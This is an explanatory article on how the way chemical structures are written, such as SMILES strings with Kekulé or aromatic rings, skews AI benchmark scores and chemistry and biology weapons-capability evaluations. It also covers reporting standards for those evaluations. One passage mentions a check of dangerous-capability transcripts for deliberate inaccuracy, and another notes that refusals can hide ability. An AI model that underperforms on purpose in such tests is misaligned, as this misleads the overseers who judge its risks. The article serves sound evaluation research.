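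Separate questions remove the inflation, but the evaluator may still choose the wrong notation by chance. The final score would then understate what the model can do in its best notation, which is a serious problem for a claim that the model cannot do something. One solution is to run the final test in every notation that nearly tied for first and report the highest score. This brings back some inflation, but an overestimate is the safer error when the aim is to show that a model lacks a capability.

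### When the notation gives away the answer

A high score supports the claim that a model can do a task only if the model got its answers from the molecule itself. In ChemIQ's bond-counting questions, canonical strings offered a shortcut because they always began at one of the marked atoms. Kikuchi and colleagues found a stronger shortcut in the toxicity dataset ClinTox and in BBBP, which covers entry into the brain.

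The researchers' network reconstructed 62% of the ClinTox molecules from the supplied strings and 94% from strings rewritten by RDKit. Oddly, a classifier still predicted toxicity better when they trained and tested it on the supplied strings.

The explanation was that some of the supplied strings used the Kekulé form for aromatic rings instead of RDKit's lower-case letters. In ClinTox, all 96 molecules written in the Kekulé form were toxic, and they made up 85.7% of the toxic molecules. In BBBP, 835 of the 843 molecules written this way pass into the brain, which is 53.6% of all the molecules that do. A model could therefore predict many of the labels from the notation alone.

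Kikuchi and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive molecule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ClinTox test set had 294 molecules, of which about 22 were toxic, and 17 of those were in the Kekulé group. A rule that labels a molecule toxic whenever it belongs to this group is right about 17 of the 22 toxic molecules and all of the others. For such a yes/no rule, AUROC is the average of the two accuracies:

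$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{17}{22} + 1\right) \approx 0.886.$$

To test whether their classifier used the same cue, the researchers left it unchanged and rewrote only the Kekulé strings in the test set, with lower-case letters for the rings. The table gives AUROC in each case.

| | ClinTox | BBBP |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules in the test set | 294 | 408 |
| Strings rewritten | 17 | 178 |
| Rule based only on ring notation | 0.886 | 0.778 |
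| Classifier, supplied strings | 0.967 | 0.960 |
| Same classifier, Kekulé strings rewritten | 0.663 | 0.873 |
| Classifier trained and tested on RDKit's strings | 0.794 | 0.897 |

Rewriting 17 of 294 strings reduced AUROC on ClinTox from 0.967 to 0.663. The 95% interval for the drop is wide, from 0.193 to 0.421, because the test set has few toxic molecules. The classifier's estimated probability of toxicity fell for all 17 rewritten molecules, by an average of 0.455. On BBBP, the estimated probability of entering the brain fell for 176 of the 178 rewritten molecules, by an average of 0.144.

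The effect on the 17 molecules is even clearer. AUROC is the share of non-toxic molecules that a toxic one outranks, averaged over the 22 toxic molecules. Only 17 of the 22 changed, so their own average must have fallen by

$$0.304 \times \tfrac{22}{17} \approx 0.39.$$

They can't have outranked more than 100% of the non-toxic molecules before rewriting, so afterwards they outranked at most about 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

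The classifier may have learned more chemistry than this drop suggests. It may have treated lower-case rings as a sign of safety, which would lead it to rate the rewritten molecules lower than their structures justified. Kikuchi and colleagues warn that the drop can't be used to divide the score exactly into a chemical part and a notational part. The last row of the table is a better guide to what the structures alone support, because RDKit writes aromatic rings the same way in every string. The classifier in that row scored 0.794 on ClinTox, well above guessing but far below 0.967.

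These were specialised classifiers trained on the dataset's labels, not general chatbots. A chatbot could learn the same cue only if it had seen labelled molecules from the dataset, either in its training data or as examples in the prompt. This could realistically happen, since Baker and colleagues' prompts for ClinTox and BBBP included labelled examples, but Kikuchi and colleagues didn't test it.

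### Why a more consistent model can score worse

Kikuchi and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut by training classifiers on both forms of every molecule, weighted equally. They did this with their own network and with MolFormer, and the table shows the MolFormer results.

| | BBBP, supplied strings | BBBP, balanced training | ClinTox, supplied strings | ClinTox, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
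| Average change in probability between the two forms | 0.217 | 0.057 | 0.570 | 0.026 |
| AUROC on the supplied strings | 0.953 | 0.929 | 0.999 | 0.811 |
| AUROC with predictions averaged over both forms | 0.891 | 0.934 | 0.707 | 0.896 |

Balanced training made the predictions much less dependent on notation, but it lowered the score on the original benchmark. A developer choosing between the two ClinTox classifiers by their scores on the supplied strings would pick the one that scored 0.999, although its predictions changed far more when the rings were written differently. When every ClinTox test string used the same notation, so that notation no longer separated toxic molecules from the rest, that classifier's AUROC was 0.694 with the Kekulé form and 0.601 with lower-case letters.

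Averaging two predictions can improve a score by itself, so the last row of the table doesn't show how well either classifier does on a single string. The 0.707 on ClinTox, for instance, is higher than that classifier's score on either form alone. Kikuchi and colleagues recommend reporting consistency alongside accuracy, since neither is enough on its own. They also accept the simpler solution of converting all strings to one form before the model receives them, as long as the developers document the procedure.

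Many researchers don't document how they prepare SMILES strings. Kikuchi and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, in August 2026 and examined 174 studies. For 71 of them (40.8%), the preparation was unclear from the article and its supplement. Linked code clarified it for 10 of the 71, leaving 61 unresolved. Missing documentation makes it harder to check whether the researchers neglected preparation or their models used a shortcut, but it doesn't show that either happened.

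Across six public datasets, 58.7% of the strings changed when RDKit rewrote them. The share ranged from 2.8% in Tox21 to 100% in BACE. Two teams that download the same dataset may therefore get different scores under the same benchmark name if only one of them rewrites the strings with RDKit.

### Safety evaluations in chemistry and biology

Developers test whether new models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and often conclude that the models cannot. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Nothing suggests that notation affected that decision, but when a model is close to a threshold, testing it in a poorly chosen notation could change the conclusion.

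The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that weak elicitation can lead evaluators to underestimate a model significantly. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as multiplying the training computation by 5 to 20. It lists techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, and choosing the best of several answers. Converting the input to a more readable notation would be a natural addition. Free software can do this, so a user who knows about such tools could get past any obstacle that conversion removes.

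Notation matters most when a question or answer contains a chemical structure or a genetic sequence. Many questions describe laboratory procedures in ordinary prose, where the choice between SMILES and MolJSON doesn't arise. Even a correct answer about a structure is only indirect evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes automated question-and-answer tests of scientific ability as difficult to interpret.

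A refusal can also look like inability. If the grader marks it as a wrong answer, the score falls even though the model may be able to answer correctly. A model might refuse more often in one notation than in another, so evaluators should count refusals separately for each notation.

### What the guidance covers

Official guidance covers elicitation in some detail but doesn't single out input notation. The International Network advises evaluators to record prompt templates, reasoning effort, sampling settings, the company serving the model and every change they make while tuning. It also says a prompt unsuited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. An evaluator who followed this advice would probably record the notation as part of the prompt, but might not think to vary it.

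The Network's document also mentions the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Notation can undermine all three. The ClinTox shortcut is a failure of internal validity, because the score partly measures how the strings were written. Testing only SMILES when users will supply names weakens external validity, and an evaluation is hard to reproduce if its report omits how the strings were prepared.

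McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and set out a more specific reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. At a minimum, developers should describe how they prompted the model, how they sampled its answers and whether it had tools. For full credit, they should also give the limits on time or tokens and, if possible, example prompts. They should report results under major alternative conditions or state that they tested none.

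STREAM's checklist has no item that directly covers input notation, but it calls for a sample question, which would often reveal it. STREAM also requires a description of the answer format and, for long tasks, mentions a standard file format for genetic sequences as an example.

### What developers disclose

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against this standard. None of the three reports gave a sample question from its benchmarks or full details of elicitation, so readers often couldn't tell which notation a test used.

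The format of a test can hide an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories when each question had a single correct option. When the test's designers required the models to select every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. An unsuitable notation could similarly hide a difference between models by keeping both scores low.

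Reed and colleagues caution that three reports from one season may not represent current practice, and their impression is that reports have become more detailed. System cards from 2026 disclose some facts about elicitation. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 changes the stated token budget for one test from one million to unlimited. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of a check in which another model graded 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

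These disclosures concern effort and willingness to answer. Finding out whether the cards also report the notation of chemical inputs would take a review like Reed and colleagues'. Outsiders can look up the questions in a public test to see which notation it uses, but for a private test the developer's report may be the only source. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses risks under Meta's safety framework, uses both public tests and private ones aimed at high-risk capabilities.

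Missing settings are common in AI evaluation generally. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results from 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting, such as the prompt template or the token limit, was missing. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outside parties supplied 16.6%.

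Comparing sources rarely makes up for missing settings, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in set-up could explain some of this disagreement, but readers can't identify those differences without the settings.

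### What a capability report should state

A report on a test that involves chemical structures or other specialised notation should include the details below. Most take only a sentence.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Input notation, and the program and version that wrote it | Others can recreate the exact strings |
| Output notation, and any template imposed on the answer | Writing errors can hide correct reasoning |
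| Notations tried, and the questions used to choose between them | Readers can judge whether selection inflated the score |
| Score and confidence interval for each notation | The best score supports a "can" claim, and the others show reliability |
| Refusals and unreadable answers, counted separately | Neither shows that the model lacks the knowledge |
| Reasoning effort, token limit, number of attempts and tools | More effort or software might remove the difficulty |
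| Model version and active safeguards | Safeguards can lower a score without removing the capability |
| Score of a simple rule that uses only the notation | A high score reveals a shortcut like the one in ClinTox |

If the labels might be linked to the notation, evaluators should also rewrite all the strings in one form and repeat the test.

A report on an imaginary model could state its central result this way: "We compared five notations on 300 questions and chose MolJSON. On 100 other questions, the model answered 84% correctly with MolJSON (95% interval 77% to 91%) and 71% with SMILES, at high reasoning effort and without tools." If the threshold for success is 75%, a reader could conclude that the model can do the task, but not that it does so reliably for people who supply SMILES. If the report gave only the 71%, a reader might wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task.
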